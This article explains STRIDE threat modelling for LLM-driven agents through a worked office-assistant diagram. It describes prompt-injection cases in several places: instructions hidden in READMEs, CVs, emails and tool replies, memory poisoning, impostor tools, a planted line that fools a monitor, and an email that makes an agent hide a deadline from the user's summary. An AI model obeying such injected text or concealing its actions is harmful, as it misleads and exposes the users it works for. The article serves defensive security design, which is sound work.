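# STRIDE threat modelling for LLM-driven agents, and why prototypes often ship without it

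## What are STRIDE and an LLM-driven agent?

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of security threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote it at Microsoft in 1999 to help product teams find weaknesses in a design before building it. Teams use it to produce a threat model, a written account of what a system is, what could go wrong with it, and what the team will do about each threat.

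An LLM-driven agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses the next action and other software carries it out. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can read a mailbox, query a database or run commands, so its errors can have effects outside the conversation. STRIDE is more than two decades older than such programs, and how well it suits them depends on how each works.

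### The 1999 memo

Kohnfelder and Garg wrote *The threats to our products* (1999) for their colleagues at Microsoft. The company's Security Task Force wanted every product team, whether it worked on Windows servers or Office, to run the threat analysis during the design phase. A team would first identify the threats, then find and close the vulnerabilities in its implementation.

The memo stayed out of public view for more than a decade. *20 Years of STRIDE*, by Shostack + Associates, still calls it revolutionary because it was the first to give structure to the search for threats. In that article, Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modelling at Microsoft, contrasts the memo with a paper on smart cards that he and Bruce Schneier wrote at about the same time. The paper reported what two experts had found by thinking hard about a problem, but it gave readers no method for doing the same.

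Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A *threat* is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources, such as its files or the data on its network. An accident that destroys data therefore counts as a threat. A *vulnerability* is the "unfortunate characteristic" that makes the threat possible, and an *attack* is what an intruder does to exploit it. For a server that holds customer records, one threat is that an outsider might read them. If the server returns records without checking who is requesting them, it has a vulnerability, and the request an outsider sends to exploit it is an attack. A team can list threats from a drawing of the system before any code exists.

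The memo illustrates each category with examples from the software of its day. Later Microsoft publications, including *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach* by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, paired each category with the security property it violates. The table combines those properties with examples based on Kohnfelder and Garg's.

| Category | Property it violates | Example in ordinary software |
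|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system establishes who its users are | An eavesdropper copies an unencrypted password and logs in as its owner |
| Tampering | Integrity: only appropriate people change data, in appropriate ways | Someone alters a message as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can act and later deny it | A user deletes sensitive files on a machine that keeps no record of file access |
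| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the intended people can read data | A server returns a file without checking whether the requester may see it |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system is ready when people need it | One process takes up all of the processor's time |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: the system explicitly allows or denies access | A missing check lets an ordinary user join the administrators' group |

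Kohnfelder and Garg warned most strongly about elevation of privilege, because an intruder with an administrator's powers can compromise the whole system without anyone noticing. Its causes include running untrusted data as code. They thought some forms of denial of service were so hard to prevent that a team could reasonably leave them open, as long as it identified them and gave its reasons. They also listed problems that software alone could not solve, including privilege misuse.

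One attack often fits several categories. An intruder who impersonates an administrator is spoofing, and gaining the administrator's access is elevation of privilege. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter, advises readers not to worry about this, since a defence against one of the overlapping threats often deals with the other. One of the textbook's authors devised the acronym, and the chapter acknowledges that it leaves some threats out. For example, a configuration error in a medical device could injure a patient, but no STRIDE category covers physical harm.

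### From brainstorming to a procedure

The six STRIDE categories alone give a team little idea of where to look for threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a September 2007 blog post, describes big meetings in which people went through the parts of a diagram and wondered what the spoofing or tampering threat to each might be, with results that were too haphazard. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack allowed that brainstorming might work for experts, but even their sessions raised doubts about completeness and about whether a second session would find the same threats. Most of the people doing the work were not experts. Microsoft had told them to "think like an attacker", which Shostack found meant as little to many engineers as telling a security specialist to think like a professional chef.

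The procedure that replaced brainstorming starts with a data flow diagram, which shows the system using four types of element. An external entity is anything outside the team's control, such as a user or another company's website. A process is code that runs. A data store is data at rest, such as a file or database. A data flow is the movement of information between any of these. The team then adds trust boundaries, dotted lines marking where data or control passes between parts it trusts to different degrees. Shostack tests for a boundary by asking whether the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Hernan and colleagues thought trust boundaries were "perhaps the most subjective" part of the diagram, because trust depends on the purpose. People who trust a dentist with their teeth would not let the dentist repair their car.

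With the diagram drawn, the team consults a chart of which categories apply to which type of element.

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | yes | | yes | | | |
| Process | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data store | | yes | logs | yes | yes | |
| Data flow | | yes | | yes | yes | |

Elevation of privilege doesn't apply to a data store, because a data store only holds data and operates at no privilege level. An external entity may be a person, whom an attacker can impersonate and who can deny an action, but "tampering" with a person makes little sense in this scheme. Hernan and colleagues gave data stores only three categories. Microsoft's 2007 post added repudiation for logs, because an attacker can flood a log with entries to hide the evidence of an action.

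In STRIDE-per-element, engineers go through the diagram and check each element against the categories for its type. For a diagram with *e* external entities, *p* processes, *s* data stores and *f* data flows, the chart gives 2*e* + 6*p* + 3*s* + 3*f* pairs of element and category to check, plus one for each store that holds logs. One user, one process, one database and four flows make 23 pairs. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and says that many of them are not meaningful. For example, it hardly matters that one caller can pose as another if any program may call the function. Shostack estimated that a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements, and a diagram with 150 elements has at least 300 pairs.

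The chart is based on experience with one company's products. It grew out of Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's unpublished analysis of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and cases that had reached Microsoft's security response team. Shostack therefore made "no claim of universal applicability" and suggested that organisations with other kinds of software might replace the list with their own. It is unclear whether flaws in agents cluster in the same places.

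Hernan and colleagues illustrate STRIDE with a fictional company, Fabrikam, which collects accounting files from its sales staff, analyses them on a server and produces weekly reports. The first diagram contained a database that nobody read, which meant that the designers had left out a user. They also redrew the sales staff's side as only external entities, because an attacker might not use Fabrikam's software to contact the server. For the flow of sales figures to the server, the STRIDE chart lists three threats to check: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The check for denial of service showed that an outage on the last day of a quarter could do the company serious financial harm, a risk that a designer could easily overlook.

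Yet the designers missed a simple attack until they consulted a prepared list of known tampering techniques. A salesperson could submit the same valid figures twice and perhaps win a trip to Hawaii. The chart had already marked that flow for tampering, but the designers could not learn from it that replaying a valid message is a form of tampering. A team new to a technology is likely to lack that kind of knowledge.

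STRIDE-per-element, which Microsoft designed for people with little security training, considers each component in isolation. A variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, considers each combination of an origin, a destination and what passes between them, such as a customer sending credentials to a cloud service, and needs a larger chart. Experiments give little reason to choose one over the other. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, found a significant difference in recall, the share of the real threats that a team identifies. They found none in precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, or in productivity, the number of correct threats found in a given time. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 master's students analyse a home-monitoring system and again found no significant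 difference in precision or productivity, though their data did not show that the variants were equivalent. With both variants, the students reported fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds.

Listing threats is only part of threat modelling. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners and researchers including Shostack, reduces the activity to four questions. The diagram answers "What are we working on?", and STRIDE helps with "What can go wrong?" To answer "What are we going to do about it?", a team has to decide how to respond to each threat. Shostack listed the options in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard defence, invent a new one with caution, or accept the risk. To answer the fourth question, "Did we do a good enough job?", a team might check that the diagram still matches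 the finished code and that every threat has a response.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The version Bolin describes runs on the user's own computer. The ordinary code around the model, which Bolin calls the harness and others call the orchestrator, does everything except generate text. Suppose a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers.

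1. The orchestrator assembles the context window, the text that the model receives at one step. In Codex this includes standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request.
2. The model generates a response. This is either a final message to the user or a tool call, a request that outside software do something. Here the model requests a command that prints the README.
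3. The orchestrator runs the command.
4. The orchestrator appends the tool call and its output to the context and sends the longer text back to the model, which can now use the contents of the README to choose its next action.

The loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. A single request may involve hundreds of tool calls. Because the context window is limited, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length.

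The model acts only by generating requests, which the orchestrator executes with whatever access it has to files, networks and accounts. After one pass through the loop, the context already contains text from OpenAI, the user and whoever wrote the README.

An agent's tools also often come from outside the team that built it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, is an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides a list of tools and their descriptions. The orchestrator gives that list to the model and passes the model's calls back to the server. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that the protocol's software kits were being downloaded more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase within the year.

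Bolin mentions two facts about MCP that a threat model would need to include. An MCP server could change its list of tools during a conversation. Codex's sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covered only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so tools from MCP servers had to enforce their own limits.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* lists web pages, documents, emails and support tickets as examples of such content. In the README example, the file's author could have included a sentence telling the agent to send the user's passwords to some address. Step four would place that sentence in the same context as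 the user's request.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a recruitment system that instructs a model to score CVs against the job requirements. A candidate could write an instruction into the CV, and the model might follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, resembles SQL injection, an almost 30-year-old technique in which someone enters database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them.

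Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The NCSC's David C, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says that "under the hood" a model makes no distinction between data and instructions. The software converts the whole context into one sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for fragments of text, and the model generates the tokens that come next. Codex gives each item in the context a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), but the role only indicates how much weight the item should have. Training can make a model more likely to respect such labels, but it doesn't guarantee the separation that a parameterised query does.

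For this reason the NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers might never fully eliminate prompt injection. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, it urged them to treat models as "confusable deputies". The phrase adapts the older term "confused deputy", which means a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a user might allow an agent to send email. A stranger has no such permission, but a sentence in the stranger's email can still lead the model to request a message, which the orchestrator then sends from the user's account. The NCSC advises developers to assume that this will sometimes happen and to design the system so that a compromised model can do only limited damage.

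## How do you draw an agent so that STRIDE can be applied?

Take an office assistant that reads a user's mail, searches company documents, keeps notes from one conversation to the next and can send mail. Apart from the data flows, a team would draw nine elements:

- two external entities: the user, and an outside correspondent who exchanges mail with the user
- three processes: the orchestrator, the model, and an MCP tool server that reads and sends the mail
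- four data stores: the mailbox, an index of company documents, the assistant's long-term memory, and a log of its actions

*Security Briefs* draws external entities as boxes, processes as circles and stores as drums. The sketch below uses square brackets, round brackets and bars for these, in the same order. Dots mark trust boundaries, and a two-headed arrow stands for two one-way flows.

```
                 (Model)
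                    ^
              ......|......
                    v
[User] <-:-> (Orchestrator) <-:-> (Tool server) <--> |Mailbox| <-:-> [Correspondent]
              ^     ^     |
              |     |     |
              v     |     v
        |Memory| |Index| |Log|
```

The team then lists the flows one direction at a time. STRIDE does not require the last column of this table, but an agent's threat model needs it.

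| | Flow | What it carries | Whose words it may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User to orchestrator | Requests and approvals | The user's |
| 2 | Orchestrator to user | Answers and requests for approval | The model's |
| 3 | Orchestrator to model | The whole context window | Everyone's |
| 4 | Model to orchestrator | Answers and tool calls | The model's |
| 5 | Orchestrator to tool server | Tool calls | The model's |
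| 6 | Tool server to orchestrator | Tool descriptions and results | The server operator's and correspondents' |
| 7 | Tool server to mailbox | Searches and mail to send | The model's |
| 8 | Mailbox to tool server | Stored messages | Correspondents' and the user's |
| 9 | Correspondent to mailbox | Incoming mail | The correspondent's |
| 10 | Mailbox to correspondent | Outgoing mail | The user's or the model's |
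| 11 | Orchestrator to memory | Notes to keep | The model's, based on anything it has read |
| 12 | Memory to orchestrator | Recalled notes | The same |
| 13 | Document index to orchestrator | Passages from documents | Those of anyone who can add a document |
| 14 | Orchestrator to log | Records of actions | The orchestrator's, with copied text |

Applied to the external entities, processes, stores and flows in turn, the element chart, with its extra category for logs, gives:

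(2 × 2) + (3 × 6) + (3 × 3 + 4) + (14 × 3) = 4 + 18 + 13 + 42 = 77

These 77 threat prompts are questions for the team, such as whether someone could tamper with the memory. More than half of them concern flows.

The drawing also has two gaps. Nobody reads the log, and nothing writes to the document index. The unread log, like the unread database in Hernan and colleagues' Fabrikam example, suggests a missing user, in this case the person who investigates when the assistant does something wrong. Drawing that person and one flow from the log would add five prompts. Leaving out whatever writes to the index matters more, because text from the index goes straight to the model.

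More detail may not improve the drawing. Michael Howard, writing for Microsoft, described a customer who had abandoned threat modelling because it seemed too complex and slow. The customer had analysed the system one function call at a time, which Howard considered far too deep for a design exercise. A team drawing an agent could make a similar mistake by giving every tool call its own circle.

### Is the model a process?

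A model could be drawn as a data store because its weights are a file, as a process because it transforms input into output, or as an external entity if another company runs it. Nagaraja and Bahsi faced this choice in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, where they diagrammed an assistant for patients and doctors. They adapted the design of openCHA, an open-source framework for conversational health agents. A task planner uses the model to work out how to answer a question, and a task executor fetches patient records, translations and medical knowledge. Their diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 flows and eight trust boundaries.

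They drew the model as a process rather than a data store because a data store would have dropped spoofing and elevation of privilege from its list of threats. An attacker might impersonate the task planner and send the model malicious prompts, or badly configured access controls might let the model reach sensitive data.

The choice also depended on where the model runs. Nagaraja and Bahsi's design runs a ready-made model on the organisation's own infrastructure. If it had called an outside provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn the model as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as its main threats. In the office assistant, that change cuts the model's six prompts to two and the total to 73. The shorter list doesn't mean less danger, because an attacker who steals the provider's access key or redirects the connection could set up a fake model, and confidential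 data now leaves the organisation with every request. The four lost prompts also include tampering, where they put prompt injection. A team that uses a provider's model would do better to keep drawing it as a process and note which threats it expects the provider to handle.

Nagaraja and Bahsi check every data store for repudiation, whereas the chart used here checks only logs. Their rule would raise the office assistant's total to 80 prompts. The extra question is useful for an agent's memory because a team may later need to know which email led the model to write a particular note.

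Under their version of the chart, the healthcare diagram produces 167 pairs of element and category. To save space, the paper works through only one element of each type. Prompt injection still turned up twice, as tampering with the flow from the user to the web application and as tampering with the model itself. Nagaraja and Bahsi found the duplication helpful because the two places suggest different defences. Security staff could filter the input, while data scientists, who often work separately from them, could train the model to refuse improper prompts.

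### Cutting the list

Six of the links in the office assistant carry traffic both ways. Merging each pair of flows reduces the number of lines from 14 to eight and the total from 77 to 59. This is reasonable for threats to the connection itself, since encryption protects both directions at once, but it works poorly for threats that come from the text. On the link between the correspondent and the mailbox, a stranger's message arrives in one direction and company secrets might leave in the other. The team can merge the flows when it examines the connection and return to the last column of the table when it examines the text.

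Encrypting a flow also doesn't establish who is at the other end. Howard describes a customer who monitored critical infrastructure through remote devices. The customer had encrypted the channel but did not authenticate the devices, so an attacker could have replaced one with a rogue device that kept reporting normal operation. An office assistant that accepts any tool server answering at the right address has the same flaw. The team would find it by checking the tool server for spoofing, a check that is still required after merging.

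Assumptions can shorten the list further if the team writes them down. For example, the team might record that only the records department can add to the document index and that someone there reviews each document. It can then set aside the prompt about tampering with the index until that arrangement changes. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, makes a broad assumption of this kind by placing a company's private document index in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. Yet it also cites evidence that a few planted documents can steer a system's answers. If any employee can upload a file, or if software indexes email attachments automatically, the assumption is false and the prompt has to go back on the list.

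Nagaraja and Bahsi narrowed their analysis most by trusting the components inside each boundary. They generally don't analyse these components directly and concentrate on flows that cross between zones. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a later study of the same healthcare assistant, keeps the eight boundaries and treats every flow across them as a potential attack vector. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), another follow-up, explicitly treats flows inside a boundary as secure "due to mutual trust".

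Suppose the office assistant's orchestrator, memory and log all run on one well-protected server. This rule then removes three flows and nine prompts. Two of those flows carry the assistant's memory, and *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes an attack through memory. In one or a few turns of normal conversation, the attacker gets an agent to save an instruction or preference about how to act. When the agent retrieves it during a later task, it changes which tools the agent chooses. The attacker needs no malicious tool and breaches no privilege boundary between components, and the attack can work even if the server is secure.

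The healthcare diagram has a similar weak point. Its orchestrator zone contains a store called the Data Pipeline, which holds material from outside sources alongside the users' prompts. Nagaraja and Bahsi identified injected metadata as a threat to this store by checking the store as an element. A team that looked only at boundary crossings could have missed it.

### Boundaries inside the context window

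The diagram needs a boundary around content as well as around machines. A boundary between machines helps a team check whether a message came from the right server. When the tool server fetches an email, it can verify the mailbox's identity and encrypt the connection, and the email can arrive unaltered, but a stranger still wrote it. The orchestrator then places the stranger's text in the context window beside the developers' instructions and the user's request.

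Several accounts from 2026 put that boundary at the point where software assembles the context. *Silent Egress* (2026) calls the component that does this a "context composer". Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones" that its established development process assumed. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as "a first-class security boundary", and any point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

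For the office assistant, a team can draw the context window as a box with six compartments: the developers' instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, emails, document passages and recalled notes. The team labels each compartment with who could have written its contents. Nothing inside the model enforces the compartments. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) reports an experiment with a prompt of this kind, in which a trusted task and policy share one labelled string with an untrusted memo. The memo is written to make forbidden personal details seem necessary for the task. The policy holds only if the model follows the labels.

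In the conference slides *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, David Brauchler (2025) of the security company NCC Group gives a strict rule for such mixtures: a developer can trust a model "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". In his example, a shopping assistant can buy products and check the weather. The user asks for the forecast, and the weather service replies that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy its author's book a hundred times. Once that reply enters the context, the model's next purchase request deserves no more trust than the weather service. By the same reasoning, a single email from outside lowers the trust that the office assistant's orchestrator can place in the model.

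*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) turns this idea into questions that software can answer while an agent runs. It defines a boundary as a place where a class of untrusted data meets a class of privileged operation. One question, "Is this text safe to place in trusted instructions?", applies both to the code that builds the prompt (flow 3 in the office assistant) and to the code that writes memory (flow 11). Flow 11 is easy to overlook because a note does no harm on the day the assistant saves it.

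*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) starts by mapping data from the point of entry to the model's response and tagging "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the map. The paper doesn't define the term, but it could mean a boundary that holds only some of the time, and the paper's own test provides a possible example. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz attacked a sandbox chatbot that took customer emails into its context, both before and after they stripped markup from the retrieved text and wrapped it in labelled tags. Indirect injection succeeded 75% of the time before the changes and 10% afterwards, though they used only ten attack prompts, run three times each. The changes help, but an attacker who can send many emails can keep trying, so a team that draws such a boundary needs a firmer one behind it.

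A designer can make the boundary firmer by using two models. In *PerMIT* (2026), a protected model chooses the agent's actions while a second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted memory. Brauchler suggests a similar split for shopping. A low-privilege model reads the product reviews and passes on only a raincoat's identifier, so the model that can make purchases never receives the reviewers' words. On the diagram, the boundary then runs between two processes instead of two kinds of text, so ordinary code can enforce it. The extra model and its two flows would add 12 prompts to the office assistant's list.

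Even the choice of which links to trust depends on the harm a team has in mind. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat their web application's users as untrusted, because a user might be an attacker. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which deals with privacy, treats the link between user and agent as trusted, because the user chose to share the information. It focuses instead on the link to the tools, whose operators have their own data policies and may receive 5 to 20 calls for a single request. An agent's diagram has to support both kinds of analysis, so it is worth adding a second label to each flow that records who will be able to read it.

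### The model's output and the credentials

If the model's output can be no more trustworthy than a stranger's email, the orchestrator has to treat it as untrusted input. Dehghantanha describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output must be validated before it is executed. The same survey puts the model's weights in the trusted computing base. These two claims are consistent because the team trusts that nobody has altered the weights, but still expects an intact model to follow a malicious instruction in its context.

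Nagaraja and Bahsi likewise drew a boundary around the model alone and treated traffic across it as a possible attack. They also left hallucination out of their study and assumed that the model's output was trustworthy. That assumption is a poor fit for an assistant that can send mail, because a mistaken message can expose the same information as a malicious one.

Checking the form of a tool call catches only some of these problems. *ToFu* (2026) notes that most tool arguments are simple types such as text or numbers. An attacker's address is valid text in the recipient field. The orchestrator therefore also has to decide whether this message may go to this person, and it can't leave that decision to the model.

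To see how much depends on the decision, Brauchler recommends replacing the model on the diagram with an attacker and asking what the attacker could reach. In the office assistant, the attacker could reach the user's mail, the document index and the memory, and could write to anyone in the user's name.

How much further the attacker could get depends on credentials, which a data flow diagram has no symbol for. The diagram looks the same whether the tool server holds a company-wide password that opens every mailbox or a token for a single user's mail, but an injected instruction could do far more damage with the password. The team should write beside each process which credentials it holds and whose authority they carry.

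Brauchler advises keeping the authorisation mechanism out of the context window and routing each operation through the user's own session. The model can then request that a message be sent but can't reveal the token used to send it. In *MemLineage* (2026), the host program around the model likewise holds the keys used to sign memory entries. The document index needs the same care, because if the orchestrator searches it with a service account, the assistant may show users documents they have no permission to open. Dehghantanha also lists this failure.

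Using the user's session keeps the assistant from exceeding the user's rights, but a malicious sender may need only those rights. The user can forward confidential mail, so an injected instruction to forward it would pass the permission check. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* relays a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email would lose access to the tool for sending mail. This blocks the attack, but it also prevents the assistant from answering mail, which is a feature people want.

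A team that keeps the feature might ask the user to approve each message. The diagram should then show the approval as part of flows 1 and 2 and note which component writes the approval prompt. Brauchler describes a user who agrees to accept a friend request while the model calls a tool that transfers money. The orchestrator can prevent this by displaying the real tool call, with its recipient and contents, instead of the model's description of it.

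### Tools added at run time

Published threat models often assume that the tools stay the same. *MemLineage* gives its agent a fixed set of functions, and *From Storage to Steering* assumes tools that the developers configured in advance. Under either assumption the diagram stays the same, but an MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation, as Bolin noted about Codex.

A first step is to split flow 6, which currently carries both the tool descriptions and the results of using the tools. The server's operator writes the descriptions, which enter the context before the assistant has read any email, while correspondents write much of the content of the results. Drawing two flows adds three prompts, and the team must then ask separately who could change a description after someone has approved it.

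The team also needs to draw how new tools are added. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* lists the skill loader, the component that loads new abilities into an agent, among the places where untrusted data can reach code execution. On the office assistant's diagram, the skill loader would be a process with a boundary in front of it and a note of who may approve additions. For servers that nobody has chosen yet, the team can draw one generic tool server outside the boundary and assume its operator is hostile.

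A new tool that reaches new data requires a new drawing. If someone connects the office assistant to a calendar through a second server, the server adds six prompts, the calendar adds three, and the four flows linking them to the rest of the system add 12, an increase of 21. If outsiders can send invitations, one more flow brings the increase to 24.

Those prompts cover each new part separately, but a new tool can also be dangerous in combination with the existing parts. If an email makes the assistant send a secret back to the email's author, the attack uses flows 9, 8, 6, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10, each of which may be working as designed. The team can look for such routes with Brauchler's source/sink matrix. They list everything that supplies text to the model along one side of a grid and everything that receives its output along the other, then check whether an attacker could use the route each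 cell represents. The office assistant has five sources besides the developers' instructions (requests, tool descriptions, emails, documents and notes) and three main sinks (answers, outgoing mail and memory), which makes 15 cells. A web browsing tool would add a source, because pages contain other people's text, and a sink, because the model can put private information into the addresses it requests. The grid would grow to 24 cells, and one of the new cells would be the route from a web page to outgoing mail.

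## How do spoofing, tampering and repudiation arise in an agent?

Of the 77 threat prompts for the office assistant, five concern spoofing, 21 tampering and six repudiation. The chart lists spoofing only for external entities and processes, because in ordinary software only a person or a running program has an identity to steal. But an agent also acts on text, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an order from the user. A team that follows the chart strictly would miss this threat.

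### Spoofing

The office assistant's model chooses a tool by reading names and descriptions that the tools' operators wrote, whereas a conventional mail program connects to the server its administrator chose. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists two ways to exploit this. A malicious tool can masquerade as a legitimate one, which the paper calls tool shadowing and classifies as spoofing. It can also have a name that differs from the real one by a look-alike character or a likely typing error, which the paper classifies as tampering. A check on who provides the tool addresses both, so the difference in classification matters little.

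Suppose someone connects the office assistant to a second tool server for calendar access, and that server also offers a tool for sending mail. The user asks the assistant to send a contract to a client. Both mail tools are in the context window, and the model calls the second server's impostor tool because its description fits the request better. The orchestrator then sends that server the contract. Encryption and certificates don't prevent this, because the second server has correctly identified itself. Nobody checked whether it should be offering a mail tool. If the server also forwards the contract to the client, the user may never notice.

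The orchestrator can close this gap by identifying each tool by its verified server as well as its name, and by keeping a list of which server may provide which function. Huang and colleagues also describe a proposal to defend against impostor tools by extending tool definitions with OAuth, a standard for granting one program limited access to another. These measures establish who published a tool, but a dishonest publisher can pass them too. They also come too late if an attacker can exploit the connection to the server. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of attacks for testing MCP systems, includes a client with a known flaw that lets a malicious server run commands on the user's computer, regardless of which tool the model chooses.

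Agents can also impersonate each other. If the office assistant takes requests from a colleague's scheduling agent, another program might claim to be that agent. Many organisations would give each agent a service account, an account for software rather than a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues against this, because developers tend to leave such accounts with long-lived credentials and permissions that nobody reviews. An agent makes the problem worse, since it chooses its actions based on inputs the developer never saw and can pass work to other agents.

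The recommended alternative gives the agent its own cryptographic identity, valid for minutes and renewed automatically. The agent also carries a token that specifies the person it acts for, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes this arrangement, called delegation, from impersonation, in which an agent uses a person's login and outside services can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the access token identifies both the user and the agent, so the office assistant's mail server could apply the user's permissions while recording that the assistant made the request.

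Checking identities at each connection isn't enough when requests pass through several programs. *AI Identity* (2026) considers mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates, insufficient for agents and describes additional tokens that carry the original identity to the final service. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a chain of delegation undermines verification for every agent after it. Even when every identity in the chain is verified, the scheduling agent may still be passing on an instruction from a malicious calendar invitation.

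Text can also pose as the user or the system. An email might contain a paragraph formatted as a developer notice, or a sentence claiming that the user has already approved a transfer. How well this works depends on the channel. *LivePI* (2026), which tests injection through different routes into an agent, found that malicious instructions in email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. In a group chat, they succeeded against every model. *LivePI* attributes the difference to channels "that the system implicitly treats as instruction-bearing". A designer who connects the office assistant to a team chat should therefore treat each participant as a separate source rather than assume that every message comes from the user.

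The orchestrator should label each piece of text according to the tool call that returned it, and ignore any origin stated in the text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a monitor replayed recorded agent runs and checked for untrusted sources. A single planted line with a false source caused a simple version of the check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the call that produced it fixed the problem. Ordinary code can then block actions based on an untrusted source, even if the model ignores the label.

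### Tampering with instructions

In conventional software, tampering means changing data that someone else relies on, and a checksum or signature can reveal the change. Indirect prompt injection can change the instructions that the model in effect follows while leaving every byte intact, so no checksum would reveal it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that closely fits the office assistant. A user asks for a summary of urgent mail. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. On the diagram, the malicious text enters at flow 9 and reaches the model through flows 8, 6 and 3. The model's request to mark the deadline email as read travels back along flows 4, 5 and 7. Flow 2 then brings the user a summary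 with no sign that the deadline is missing.

This scenario was one of 41 in a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. To succeed, an attacker had to trigger the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike a real attacker, participants could read the preceding conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, but each attack had only one turn to work.

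Newer models resist better, although the gap between makers is wide. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark that measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
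| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Gray Swan, the security company behind this benchmark, also tests models with an automated attacker called Shade. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against reading too much into Shade comparisons between models, because Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models and it replays recorded conversations that can produce odd behaviour in a model that did not generate them.

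OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train and to test the new model, so an attacker using different methods might do better. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only about 0.05% of direct attacks. These rates are shares of attempts in a test environment and don't directly measure how often real users will suffer a breach.

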